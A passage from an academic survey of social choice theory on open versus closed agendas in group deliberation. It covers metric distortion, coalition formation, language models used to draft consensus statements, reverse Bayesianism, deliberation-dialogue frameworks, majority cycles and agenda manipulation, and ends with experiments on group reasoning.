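Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) face the same difficulty with small groups in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*. Their model has no latent options, because the list is complete before anyone talks. If every group may choose its favourite from the whole list, each could choose something only its members like. The distortion can then be as high as 3, whatever rule combines the groups' choices.

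The remedy is to have each group discuss just two options and pick one. The Copeland rule then selects the option that wins the most of these pairwise contests. For comparison, without discussion, a voting rule that uses only members' rankings of the options can't guarantee a distortion below 3, or below 2.11 if it can choose partly at random.

| How a group chooses | Group size | Distortion with discussion | Best possible guarantee without it |
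|---|---|---|---|
| It picks the option with the smaller total distance to its members | 3 | At most 2.78 | 3 |
| It picks at random, with odds that depend on how strongly members feel | 4 | At most 1.91 | No lower than 2.11 |

In both models, the distortion approaches 1 as the groups get larger. In the first model, groups of two are too small to keep the distortion low, and it can reach 4.41.

Small groups do better because members can convey how strongly they feel. If one member cares strongly about the first option and another is indifferent, the member who cares persuades the other, and the group picks that option. Their ballots would have shown only that one member preferred it and the other ranked the options equally. Goel and colleagues assume that groups weigh these feelings well, so the results show what discussion could achieve at its best. The results count against the idea that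 opening up the agenda always helps, but they leave the closed-agenda argument unanswered.

### Coalitions against the status quo

The model in *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) requires less of members, who don't have to find the best deal or say how much they like it. They support a proposal only if it is closer to their own position than the status quo is. Members form coalitions around proposals and, because they want to be on the winning side, move to a larger coalition if they approve of its proposal. The process succeeds if it ends with the largest possible coalition behind a proposal that has the most supporters.

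Whether it succeeds depends on which moves members can make and on the shape of the space.

| Move | What happens | Where it guarantees success |
|---|---|---|
| Single switch | One member joins a coalition at least as large as their own | Not even on a line |
| Follow | A whole coalition adopts another coalition's proposal | On a line |
| Merge | Two whole coalitions unite behind a new proposal | On a line, and on trees with the status quo at the root |
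| Compromise | Members of two coalitions who approve of a new proposal leave to form a coalition larger than either | In all of these, and in ordinary space with any number of dimensions if members can propose every point |

This example shows why members may have to leave some allies behind. Proposals are points on a plane, with the status quo at (0, 0). Ann, Ben and Cat back (−3, 3), and three others back (3, 3).

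| Member | Position | Distance to the status quo | Distance to (−3, 3) | Distance to (3, 3) | Distance to (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (−3, 3) | 4.2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | (−3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Cat | (−4, 0) | 4 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 5 |

The members of the other coalition, Dan, Eve and Fay, are their mirror images at (3, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 0). Nobody prefers the other side's proposal to the status quo, so nobody will switch. Then someone suggests (0, 3). Ann, Ben, Dan and Eve would all support it, but Cat and Fay would rather keep the status quo. The two coalitions therefore can't merge, but the four who support the compromise form a new coalition that replaces both.

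In the version Elkind and colleagues give, these are the only proposals, so four is the most support any of them can get. If members can propose any point on the plane, a proposal can get five supporters. The point (−0.5, 1) is closer than the status quo to everyone except Fay, so Cat can join the other four in supporting it. No proposal can get more than five, because Cat and Fay want to move in opposite directions.

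This also shows a weakness in measuring success by the number of supporters. The new proposal is a much smaller change than (0, 3). With ordinary straight-line distance, moving a proposal towards the status quo never loses a supporter, so a best-supported proposal can be as small a change as one likes. A group that uses only this measure may agree to change almost nothing.

The guarantee for compromises fails when a proposal is a set of yes-or-no decisions on three or more issues. Suppose there are three issues and the status quo is "no" on each.

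| Member | Would like to change | Coalition's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue 1 | Change issue 1 |
| 2 | Issue 2 | Change issue 2 |
| 3 | Issues 1 and 2 | Change issue 2 |
| 4 | Issue 3 | Change issue 3 |
| 5 | Issues 1 and 3 | Change issue 3 |

Members 1, 3 and 5 all prefer changing issue 1 alone to changing nothing, and no proposal has more supporters. But if Member 1 approaches either of the larger coalitions, only one person will join, and the new pair will be no larger than the coalition that person left. All three coalitions therefore have to negotiate at once. With four issues, five coalitions may have to. Member 1 was proposing the best option from the start, so the agenda isn't the obstacle.

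Elkind and colleagues' model shows when an open agenda is enough for a group to find what most members would support. It assumes that a member or an outside mediator will suggest new proposals, but doesn't explain how anyone thinks of them, which is the step the closed-agenda argument is about.

### A language model as mediator

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, use a language model for that step. In their version, the proposals are sentences, and a program converts each one into a list of 512 numbers intended to capture its meaning. The distance between two lists can then represent how much the sentences differ. When two coalitions might join forces, the language model writes ten sentences that combine their proposals. The mediator picks the one closest to the average of the two proposals, giving more weight to the larger coalition's.

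The convergence results of Elkind and colleagues carry over to this procedure only if a coalition moves unanimously, its members follow the approval rule exactly, and they move only to larger coalitions that they strictly prefer. For everything else, Briman and colleagues rely on simulations. They also assume that the mediator knows every member's ideal sentence, and that members prefer whichever sentence is closer to their own. The second assumption is doubtful for some disagreements. "Tax petrol to slow global warming" and "Do not tax petrol to slow global warming" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so a program could place them close together even though their supporters disagree completely. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold.

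The tests used simulated members instead of people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote both the members' ideal sentences about global warming and the compromises. With the best instructions, a majority coalition formed after an average of 4.8 proposals, compared with 7.5 when the model wrote one sentence each time instead of ten, and about 42 when it wrote random sentences. The mediator clearly reduced the number of proposals needed, but if random sentences can also eventually gain a majority, reaching one is weak evidence that a sentence is a good compromise.

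### Guarantees over every possible statement

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example of a closed agenda. Voters could choose to stay in the European Union or leave it, but not any arrangement in between, even if far more people might have supported one. In the paper's approach, participants describe their views in their own words, and the options are all the statements anyone could write on the topic.

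A procedure can learn about this enormous set only by asking two kinds of question, which a language model answers:

- How highly would this person rate this statement?
- Which statement would get the highest rating from the $r$-th most satisfied person in this group?

If $r$ is the size of the whole group, the answer to the second question is the statement that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. If $r$ is 1, the answer is a statement that suits one person perfectly.

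Fish and colleagues use these questions to summarise a population's opinions in a short list of statements. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure looks for the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is greatest. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, sets those people aside and repeats the process with everyone else.

The resulting list satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that each statement represents an equal share of the people, here 20, and that no group of 20 would all rate another statement at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

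To prove this, suppose there were 20 such people, who would all give some missing statement at least a 5. Just before the procedure first assigned a statement to one of them, all 20 were still waiting, so there was a statement whose twentieth-highest rating was at least 5. The procedure must have chosen that statement or one at least as good by this measure, and everyone it assigned to the chosen statement rated it at least a 5. So one of the 20 got a statement they rated at least a 5, which contradicts the assumption.

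*Generative social choice* was the only method of producing group statements with a provable guarantee of representation, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). This guarantee covers every possible statement, including those nobody has written.

The proof assumes perfect answers, and the model must be able to consider enough people's views at once. If it could consider only 16 of the 100 people at a time, no procedure could guarantee representation, however many questions it asked. But if people's preferences have some structure, such as a few underlying dimensions, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

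When Fish and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the first question, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The second question was harder because the model had trouble picking out people who might agree with each other, so a separate program grouped similar participants and the model wrote statements for those groups. In a pilot survey on abortion policy, 84 of 100 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for statements from a list the model wrote in response to a single request.

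In *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show how the guarantee weakens when the answers are only roughly right. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, and the statements the model writes have at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones. The procedure may then overlook a group's complaint unless the group is at least 25% larger than it would otherwise need to be and its members' assigned statements fall more than two points short of the level they could all have had. No procedure relying on such answers can promise an allowance smaller than two points.

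Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its average ratings were higher than those of four simpler methods, but GPT-4o supplied the ratings. The researchers predicted ratings one way to build the lists and another way to judge them, and the two sets of predictions were only weakly correlated. This made the test more independent, but it also means that at least one of the two is a poor predictor of the ratings people would have given.

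This answers much more of the closed-agenda argument than a grid does. "Open the window in the next room" is a seven-word sentence, so it is in the set of possible statements before either of Follett's readers thinks of it. If the procedure had to produce just one statement for the two readers, it would look for the one with the highest rating from whichever reader liked it less, which could well be this sentence. But the model would need to be given the readers' reasons and the fact that the next room was empty. If it had only "I want it open" and "I want it shut", any such proposal would be a guess. It is harder to say whether the set also contains options that nobody could yet have conceived.

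### Who decides what the model is likely to write

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for a single statement rather than a list of five, which can represent a divided population without settling anything. In the Habermas Machine, an earlier system for writing group statements, a language model drafts several statements and a voting rule picks one. Chooi and colleagues object that the chosen statement may suit a narrow majority and leave out everyone else's views.

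Their alternative gives every minority a veto in proportion to its size. Let $D$ be the distribution of statements that a language model would write if someone ran it again and again. A coalition $T$ of the $n$ members can block a statement if its members all prefer a sufficiently large share of the other statements:

$$\text{share of } D \text{ that everyone in } T \text{ prefers} > 1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon$$

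Here $\epsilon$ is a small margin of error. If we ignore it, 30% of the members can block a statement when they all prefer more than 70% of the model's statements to that one.

If members take turns striking out the statements they like least, each removing a share of $(1-\epsilon)/n$, a share of $\epsilon$ is always left, and no coalition can block anything in it. Chooi and colleagues prove that a procedure can find such a statement with high probability from a random sample of statements and members. The number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, and no procedure can succeed with substantially fewer in the worst case. In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, ordinary voting rules sometimes chose statements that a coalition could easily have blocked. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually did well, but much less well when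 they were poorly matched to the population.

The guarantee depends on the distribution $D$. Suppose 1% of the model's statements insult a minority that makes up 5% of the group. The minority prefers the other 99%, which is more than 95%, so it can block the insults. If 10% of the statements were insults, it would prefer only the other 90%, which is less than 95%, and could no longer count on blocking them, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Whoever chooses or adjusts the model therefore has some of the power once held by the person who drew up the ballot. Chooi and colleagues accept that members must find the distribution broadly acceptable.

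Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, call this "a new form of agenda control". They try to limit it by building fairness into how the statement is written. Each member has a personal language model, which gives the probability of every possible next word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of those that appear in a statement gives the chance that the member's model would have written it, which Blair and Larson treat as a measure of how much the member likes the statement.

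They then choose a lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of members' expected scores. No coalition can object to this lottery, in the sense that, for example, a quarter of the members given control of a quarter of the probability could not use it to make one of themselves better off without making another worse off.

This makes the trade-offs between members explicit, but it doesn't remove control over the agenda. If a separate reference model proposes which words to consider at each step, the process can't produce a statement that needs any other word. The measure of preference is also questionable, because people may approve of a sentence they would never have written.

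Fish and colleagues suggest a different safeguard. Members would vote on the model's list together with statements that other participants wrote, and adopt the list only if none of the participants' statements revealed a group that the list had failed to represent. This protects members from being represented worse than they would have been by their own proposals, but it would not detect a good statement that neither the model nor any participant had thought of.

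Even a perfect version of these systems would work from the preferences people had before they heard one another. Suppose Southtown's committee members each wrote down their views on the footbridge. A language model could read all three answers and draft "Keep the bridge open, because the report is about another bridge." To be accurate, it would then have to predict that the two members who wanted to close the bridge would rate this statement poorly. They might rate it highly after seeing the front page of the report, but in these models nobody shows it to them. Fain and colleagues leave changes of opinion during bargaining as an open question, and Briman and colleagues list persuasion among the things they hope to add.

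## Options nobody had conceived, and what they do to the vote

The closed-agenda argument works only if the agenda $X$ leaves something out. If $X$ already contains everything a group could do, no discussion can end outside it. Arrow's basic set of all conceivable alternatives is an agenda of this kind, and so is the set of all possible statements. Enlarging the agenda is a good reply to the argument for latent options, such as a budget halfway between two that people have proposed. It is less convincing for an *unconceived option*, one that no member, and perhaps no modeller, could have described before the discussion.

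### An agenda that contains everything

Suppose a club in 1925 wants to stop people from forging postal votes. The set of all possible statements includes "Have members sign their votes with public-key cryptography", because it is a sentence in ordinary letters. But nobody invented public-key cryptography until about 1970, so the club's members could not have said whether they preferred it to a witness's signature.

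An aggregation rule for $X$ needs a profile in which every member's position covers $X$. If $X$ includes options that members can't describe when the discussion starts, the rule can in principle select those options, but the members can't yet supply the rankings it needs.

*Arrow and Democratic Practice* suggests one reason not to worry about this. It considers an option that people would prefer if it weren't too complex for them to understand, and argues that democracy should not require more than human cognitive powers. That is fair for an option that members couldn't understand even after an explanation, but many unconceived options are easier to understand. A member may grasp one within seconds of hearing it, even if they would never have thought of it alone.

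A defender of the enlarged agenda could also say that members already have attitudes to options they have never considered, because they are disposed to react to them in certain ways. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, argues that a theory of growing awareness has to take such dispositions into account. A profile of dispositions might therefore exist from the start. But nobody could collect it on a ballot, because someone would first have to think of each option and tell the members what it is. A member's reaction may also depend on what else she has heard by then.

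Members could instead rank a placeholder such as "something else". Suppose two of three members rank it above both x and y, and it wins. The committee has then decided to keep looking, but it has no plan. One of the two might want something cheaper than x and the other something more ambitious than y, so no actual proposal may please them both.

Theorists of individual belief use similar placeholders. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and who assign a probability and a value to doing so. Critics consider such "catch-all" possibilities defective, but de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard probability theory can handle discoveries by treating them as refinements of possibilities a person already had. On that view, "something else" divides into the new option and whatever remains unknown. This is a sensible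 way to represent a member's willingness to keep looking, but it does not supply the member's ranking of the new option, which a voting rule needs.

### How a discovery changes one person's beliefs

The best-known theory of what should happen when somebody becomes aware of a new possibility is in *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010). It starts from the options a person knows about, called acts, and the results those options might have. A *state* specifies the result of every option, so with two options and two possible results there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third result raises the number to 3² = 9, and discovering a third option instead raises it to 2³ = 8.

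Their rule is that a discovery should not change the relative probabilities of the old states. If $\pi$ gives the probabilities before the discovery and $\pi^*$ those after it, then for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that the person thought possible,

$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')}=\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}$$

Under "reverse Bayesianism", when new possibilities appear, the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion. The name comes from the contrast with ordinary Bayesian learning, in which evidence rules out some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion.

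One of Karni and Vierø's examples is Columbus, who could not have listed finding a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. Suppose a captain in his position puts his chance of reaching India at 30%, of turning back at 50% and of sinking at 20%. If he then learns that an unknown continent might be in the way and gives that a 40% chance, his other probabilities should fall to 18%, 30% and 12%, which keeps the ratio between them at 3 to 5 to 2.

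When someone discovers a new option, each old state splits into several new ones. Suppose a committee member is comparing two ways to get people across a river, repairing a footbridge or replacing it, and somebody suggests a ferry.

| What would work | Before the suggestion | Ferry would work too | Ferry would not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and replacement | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Repair only | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
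| Replacement only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In each row, the last two numbers add up to the first. The member still thinks repair has a 70% chance of working and replacement a 50% chance. She gives the ferry a 40% chance, so if she cares only about what works, she ranks it last. But the rule would also have let her give the ferry a 90% chance in every row, and then she would have ranked it first. The rule preserves her ranking of the old options but does not determine where the new one goes.

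Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict how probable a person will find a new event, but they reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where people's starting probabilities come from either. This seems a good defence of a theory about one person, but in a group, the probabilities it leaves out may be what members disagree about. Three people can all follow the rule and keep their rankings of repair and replacement, yet each rank the ferry in a different place.

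People can also discover a connection between a known option and a known result. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They did not know that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. Karni and Vierø apply the same proportional rule here, moving some probability to states that the person had thought impossible. A later version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allows a discovery to rule out states that had seemed possible.

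### When a new possibility changes the old comparisons

Reverse Bayesianism requires that becoming aware of a new possibility not change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that rationality always requires this. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone points out a possibility you had not thought of, that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship.

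In another example, a cinema will show a foreign-language film, either a thriller or a comedy, and you think the two equally likely. You then realise for the first time that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You now put the chance that the language is easy at 80%, and think that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two original possibilities has changed.

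A defender of the rule could divide this into two steps. You first become aware of the language's difficulty, which changes no ratios, and then learn something about the film in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing would prompt the second step, since you receive no further evidence. They accept that the rule may hold in narrower settings, such as those Karni and Vierø describe.

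Mahtani presents a different problem with two examples that look identical on paper.

| | First possibility | Second possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is singing in the shower of a shared flat | The landlord: 0.5 | Bob, the only tenant you know of: 0.5 | Another tenant |
| Someone is about to toss a coin | Heads: 0.5 | Tails, with a lion on it: 0.5 | Tails, with Stonehenge on it |

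In the first case, you might reasonably move to 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for another tenant. In the second, heads should stay at 0.5, and the two kinds of tails should share the other half. The starting probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these can give both answers. The answers differ because of what you know about coins and flats. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that a theory should first describe how a person's set of possibilities changes, and only then how probabilities extend to the new set.

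So in a meeting, a new option can change how members rank the old ones. Suppose a club is choosing between a hotel in the city and one in the country, and most members prefer the country. Someone suggests meeting online. Nobody likes the idea or votes for it, but it reminds people how long they would spend travelling, and the city hotel wins. A modeller who added "online" to the earlier rankings without reordering the hotels would have predicted that the country hotel would still win.

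### Rules for a discussion with an open agenda

Another way to model unconceived options is to describe what people may do in a discussion and let them supply the content. McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007), in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, present what they call the first formal framework for discussions of this kind. An earlier version by the same researchers, Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, was meant for computer programs that have to decide something together, but people could follow it too. It has eight stages:

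| Stage | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Open | Raise a question about what to do |
| Inform | Discuss the question, goals, constraints, facts and criteria |
| Propose | Suggest possible actions |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals in the light of the criteria |
| Revise | Change the proposals, or the question, goals, constraints or criteria |
| Recommend | Recommend one action, which the others accept or not |
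| Confirm | Confirm that everyone accepts it |
| Close | End the discussion |

The stages follow a loose order. Participants must share some information before anyone makes a proposal, and they need a proposal before they can consider, revise or recommend it. They can return to earlier stages as often as they like until a successful confirmation ends the discussion.

Apart from entering and leaving, participants can make six kinds of move: propose something, assert it, ask for a justification, state a preference between two actions, ask the group to decide on an action, or take back an earlier move. They may state a preference only after someone has evaluated both actions, so that others have something to question. Besides actions, they can propose facts, goals, criteria and even the question the group is trying to answer.

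In Hitchcock and colleagues' example, three participants discuss the possible health risks of mobile phones. They start with two criteria, degree of risk and economic cost, and two options, banning sales and doing nothing. One participant says a ban is safest, and another says it is expensive. The first then proposes limiting people's use of phones. The third introduces a new criterion, feasibility, and says that limiting use would be impractical. The first participant now prefers a ban. The new option and the new criterion each came up in response to what someone had just said.

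Hitchcock and colleagues take this pattern from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who holds that people can answer an objection by changing the proposal. If critics say that a law allowing euthanasia would let greedy relatives abuse the sick, its supporters can add a requirement that patients be of sound mind and consent in advance. This at least partly explains where new options come from. The supporters learn from the objection what the proposal has to avoid, and the revised law is an option neither side had put forward.

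Hitchcock and colleagues also reject a common assumption in computer science, that participants should propose only what they have good arguments for. The best option for the group might be one that no participant can fully argue for at the outset, so this assumption could keep it from being proposed. They even welcome whimsical proposals, because these can prompt other participants to think of new ideas.

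The framework allows new options to be added at almost any time, but it does not generate them. A program that follows it needs a separate mechanism for generating proposals, and Hitchcock and colleagues do not specify how that would work. They also require unanimity and leave majority voting for later work. If participants voted at the end, this would be a talk-then-vote procedure, with an agenda made up of whatever they had proposed by then.

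Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2016), in *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, think the framework makes too little room for new facts. In one of their examples, Brian's scanner puts a black line down every page, and he follows the manufacturer's instructions without success. Unless that failure enters the discussion, a program acting for him would keep recommending the same instructions. Once he tells his wife Anna what he has tried and shows her a plastic part with a black mark on it, she suggests using a cleaning pad, which works.

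Walton and colleagues add a move called "disclose", which lets a participant introduce a fact in the middle of an argument. Participants in the 2001 version could already return to the inform stage at almost any time, but the new move makes the connection between facts and options explicit. In their disaster-relief example, one program aims to cut off a contaminated water supply, and another needs water to build a field hospital in the same place. The second program learns about the contamination, and about excavators that would prevent the hospital from running there, and decides to build it somewhere else.

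If new information can always lead to new proposals, the discussion may never end. Walton and colleagues give ten criteria for judging when a group has deliberated well enough to stop. The criteria include how thoroughly people criticised each proposal, whether dominant personalities had too much influence, and whether the group discussed every proposal it should have. Members can check most of these at least roughly, but they can't check for a proposal that nobody has thought of. They must also agree that they have met the criteria, so someone who dislikes the likely decision could prolong the discussion by claiming that they haven't. Walton and colleagues accept that a group short of time may have to take a vote.

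### A late option can undo a majority decision

Open discussion may make a group's decision harder by the time it votes. In his 1996 article, *The Possibility of Rational Outcomes from Democratic Discourse and Procedures*, van Mill argued that stability and openness conflict. List quotes his warning, "Too much participation and we do not get stability". Van Mill thought that too little participation makes the system overly constrained. He wanted rules of discussion that would produce stable decisions without destroying the freedom and equality that make those decisions legitimate.

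Suppose three voters choose between x and y, and x wins 2 to 1. Then somebody proposes z, and nobody changes their mind about x and y.

| | Ranking before z | Ranking after z |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x, y | x, y, z |
| Voter 2 | x, y | z, x, y |
| Voter 3 | y, x | y, z, x |

Now z beats x with the votes of Voters 2 and 3, y beats z with the votes of Voters 1 and 3, and x still beats y, so the group has a majority cycle instead of a clear winner.

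Adding an option usually does not create a cycle. Each voter can place z first, second or last, which makes 27 combinations. In 16 of them, x still beats both others. In nine, z beats both and becomes the new winner. Only two produce a cycle. People do not rank real options at random, but the count shows that with three voters a cycle requires a rather special pattern. If all three had preferred x to y, adding z could not have produced a cycle.

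A new option can also produce a clear winner when the existing options form a cycle. If everyone ranks a new option w above x, y and z, it beats each of them by 3 to 0. The other three still form a cycle, but w wins whatever order the group votes in. In Follett's library example, both readers likewise preferred opening the window next door to either of the original options.

An option does not have to be that popular to help. Suppose all three voters in the cycle rank w second:

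| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | w | y | z |
| Voter 2 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 3 | y | w | z | x |

Although w is nobody's favourite, it beats each of the other options by 2 to 1. There are 64 ways to place w in the three rankings, and it beats everything else in 17 of them. In the other 47, the group still has no Condorcet winner, so it is no worse off in that respect than before. A group in a cycle therefore has good reason to keep looking for options. The risk is greater for a group that already has a clear winner, because a new option could leave it without one.

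### More dimensions, less stability

The danger grows when options can vary in several ways at once. If a legislature is choosing a single tax rate and preferences are single-peaked, the median member's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Ingham (2013) explains in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* that when a legislature divides a budget among three categories, a Condorcet winner almost never exists, even if everyone likes compromises, and a tiny change in preferences could remove any that did. With more dimensions, members have more opportunities to trade, because two people who care about different things can usually find a change that both would like at somebody else's expense.

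In Chung and Duggan's summary, Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that when options vary in several dimensions and no option is unbeatable, a series of majority votes can typically lead from any option to any other. Whoever controls the sequence of proposals can therefore get almost any result. This can happen, for example, when three people vote on how to divide £100 and proposals may leave some of the money unspent.

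| | Olga | Pia | Raj | Unspent | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Pia, Raj |
| Second proposal | 1 | 1 | 98 | 0 | Olga, Raj |
| Third proposal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 96 | Olga, Pia |

Each proposal passes by 2 to 1, and at the end everyone has less than they started with. For this to happen, they would have to vote without looking ahead, since people who saw where the sequence was going might refuse to take part.

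Ingham points out that writers use "cycle" to mean either a pattern of preferences in which every option loses to another, or a group that keeps changing its decision. McKelvey's theorem describes what cyclic preferences make possible, and does not predict that a group will keep changing its decision. Laboratory committees can reach fairly stable decisions even when their members' preferences allow no Condorcet winner. Ingham argues that the political theorist Gerry Mackie was wrong to take such experiments as a refutation of the theorems. When such a committee settles on an option, a majority would still have preferred a different one.

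All of this concerns latent options, because the modeller specifies the space in advance. An option nobody had conceived may add a dimension to that space as well as a point. If people have been arguing only about cost and a suggestion makes them think about safety too, their existing options now differ in two ways instead of one. The suggestion may have improved their understanding while removing the shared line that kept their majority decisions stable.

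### Proposing an option in order to win

William Riker believed that politicians cause this deliberately. Those who keep losing on the existing issues have a reason to raise another that will divide the winners, and Riker called the art of doing so "heresthetic". In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he described the rise of slavery as a national issue in the United States this way. The Democrats had usually won when politics was mainly about economic policy, and their opponents used slavery to split them into northern and southern factions, which helped Abraham Lincoln win in 1860.

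The three-voter example shows how a voter on the losing side can gain by proposing another option. Voter 3's first choice, y, has just lost to x. He proposes z, his second choice, and the group votes for z over x. He then asks for a vote on y against z, and y wins.

Riker drew a bleak conclusion about democracy from such cases. Mackie's *All Men Are Liars* describes the school of thought Riker led as one that regards both democratic voting and democratic discussion as generally meaningless. Mackie has also disputed Riker's history of the slavery issue. Even if Riker was right about politicians' motives, his conclusion about democracy does not follow. Slavery was a moral catastrophe that national politics had often avoided, and an issue can deserve attention even when the person who raises it hopes to gain from it. Voter 3's z might also be a good proposal, and the other members can judge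 that without knowing why he made it.

Removing an option can be as useful as adding one. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (2001), Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton treated candidates as people who care who wins if they don't, and asked whether a voting rule could ensure that no candidate ever gained by withdrawing. If there are at least three candidates and none of them votes, only a dictatorship can do this while also electing any candidate whom all the voters rank first.

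The cycle of x, y and z shows why. Suppose the rule picks x, and that a simple majority decides whenever only two candidates are left. If y withdraws, z beats x. So if y prefers z to x, y has a reason to withdraw, since y would lose either way. If the rule had picked y or z, one of the losing candidates would have been in the same position.

For a committee, the theorem means that members may hold back proposals, or make proposals they expect to lose, to affect which other proposal wins. The problem disappears if there is a Condorcet winner and the rule always picks it. Removing a losing option then leaves the winner undefeated, and adding an option changes the result only if a majority prefers the new option to the old winner.

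### When to stop taking proposals

The simplest remedy is a deadline. If proposals close before the first vote, Voter 3 can't wait to see y lose before he mentions z. That prevents some of the manoeuvres Riker described and guarantees that the group will finish. It does not prevent a cycle, because z may already be on the list. It also excludes an option like w if somebody thinks of it after the deadline, and it gives power to whoever sets the deadline. A deadline works best when members have had enough time to look for options and delay would do harm.

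A group could instead keep the agenda open but rule that an option can't return once it has lost a vote. After y has lost to x, Voter 3 can get z, his second choice, but not y. If the number of options is limited, the voting must end, since every vote removes one. But the result depends on the order in which people think of the options. If someone had proposed z before y, z would have beaten x and then lost to y. The rule also gives little protection when options can vary continuously, because a loser can change his proposal by a pound and present it as a new one.

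A group can also make its decisions hard to reopen. Suppose once x has won, a new option can replace it only with the support of more than two-thirds of members. With three voters, z fails because only two of them support it, but an option that all three prefer to x still passes.

With three options, this threshold rules out cycles. In a cycle, more than two-thirds of the members would support each of the three steps, so fewer than a third would fail to support any given step. Even combined, these three groups would not include every member, so at least one member would have to support all three steps. That member would have to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which is impossible.

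For the same reason, an open agenda is difficult to protect from cycles. The threshold has to be more than $(k-1)/k$ with $k$ options, or more than three-quarters with four. Ingham notes that when there are at least as many options as people, all but one person may prefer some other option to whichever one the group chooses. If nobody knows how many options will turn up, only unanimity is certain to prevent cycles. Under unanimity, every change benefits everyone, so the group can never return to an option it has left. But a single member can also keep a bad decision in place. Unanimity suits a group whose first decision is at least tolerable to everyone, and would be unfair if the first vote had been rushed or if one faction had chosen the original options.

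Some new options need no special rule. If the number of members is odd, z lies on the line they already share, and their preferences remain single-peaked once it is included, the median voter's favourite wins as before. A new tax rate between two existing ones is an example. A suggestion that introduces a new consideration may not meet these conditions, and such suggestions are often what make discussion worthwhile.

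When a decision is reversible, a group can also close the agenda for a fixed period rather than permanently. This is consistent with Gutmann and Thompson's view that decisions should bind for a time but stay open to challenge. Members who think of something better have to wait for the review, and the others can rely on the decision until then. A committee that closes a footbridge for a year can consider a ferry when the year is up. If it is considering demolishing the bridge, it should look harder for other options before it votes.

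## What experiments show about talking and counting votes

If discussion only adds up the positions members bring to it, applying an aggregation rule before anyone speaks should give the same result. A group that talks may do worse than one that votes immediately if discussion spreads evidence unevenly. Psychologists and economists have tested both ideas, mostly by comparing people's answers before a discussion with the group's decision.

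### When one member is right and the others are not

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Many people think the answer depends on whether Linda is married.

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) describes an experiment in which 98 students in Switzerland tried this puzzle alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five until they agreed. In the 22 groups analysed, 22% of members were right before the discussion and 63% afterwards.

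In eleven of these groups, at least one member had already found the correct answer, and all eleven groups ended up with it. In five of them, all the other members shared the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have chosen it. Following the most confident member would have failed in four of the eleven.

A rule that answers "yes" whenever at least one member does could match these results, but only because "yes" is correct here. The students later solved a similar puzzle whose correct answer was "cannot be determined", and under this rule a single mistaken "yes" would have misled the whole group. On the earlier puzzle, everyone in three other groups began with "cannot be determined", and discussion led them to "yes". Any rule that respects unanimity would have kept their wrong answer, just as a rule that keeps every shared criterion could not give Mary the job.

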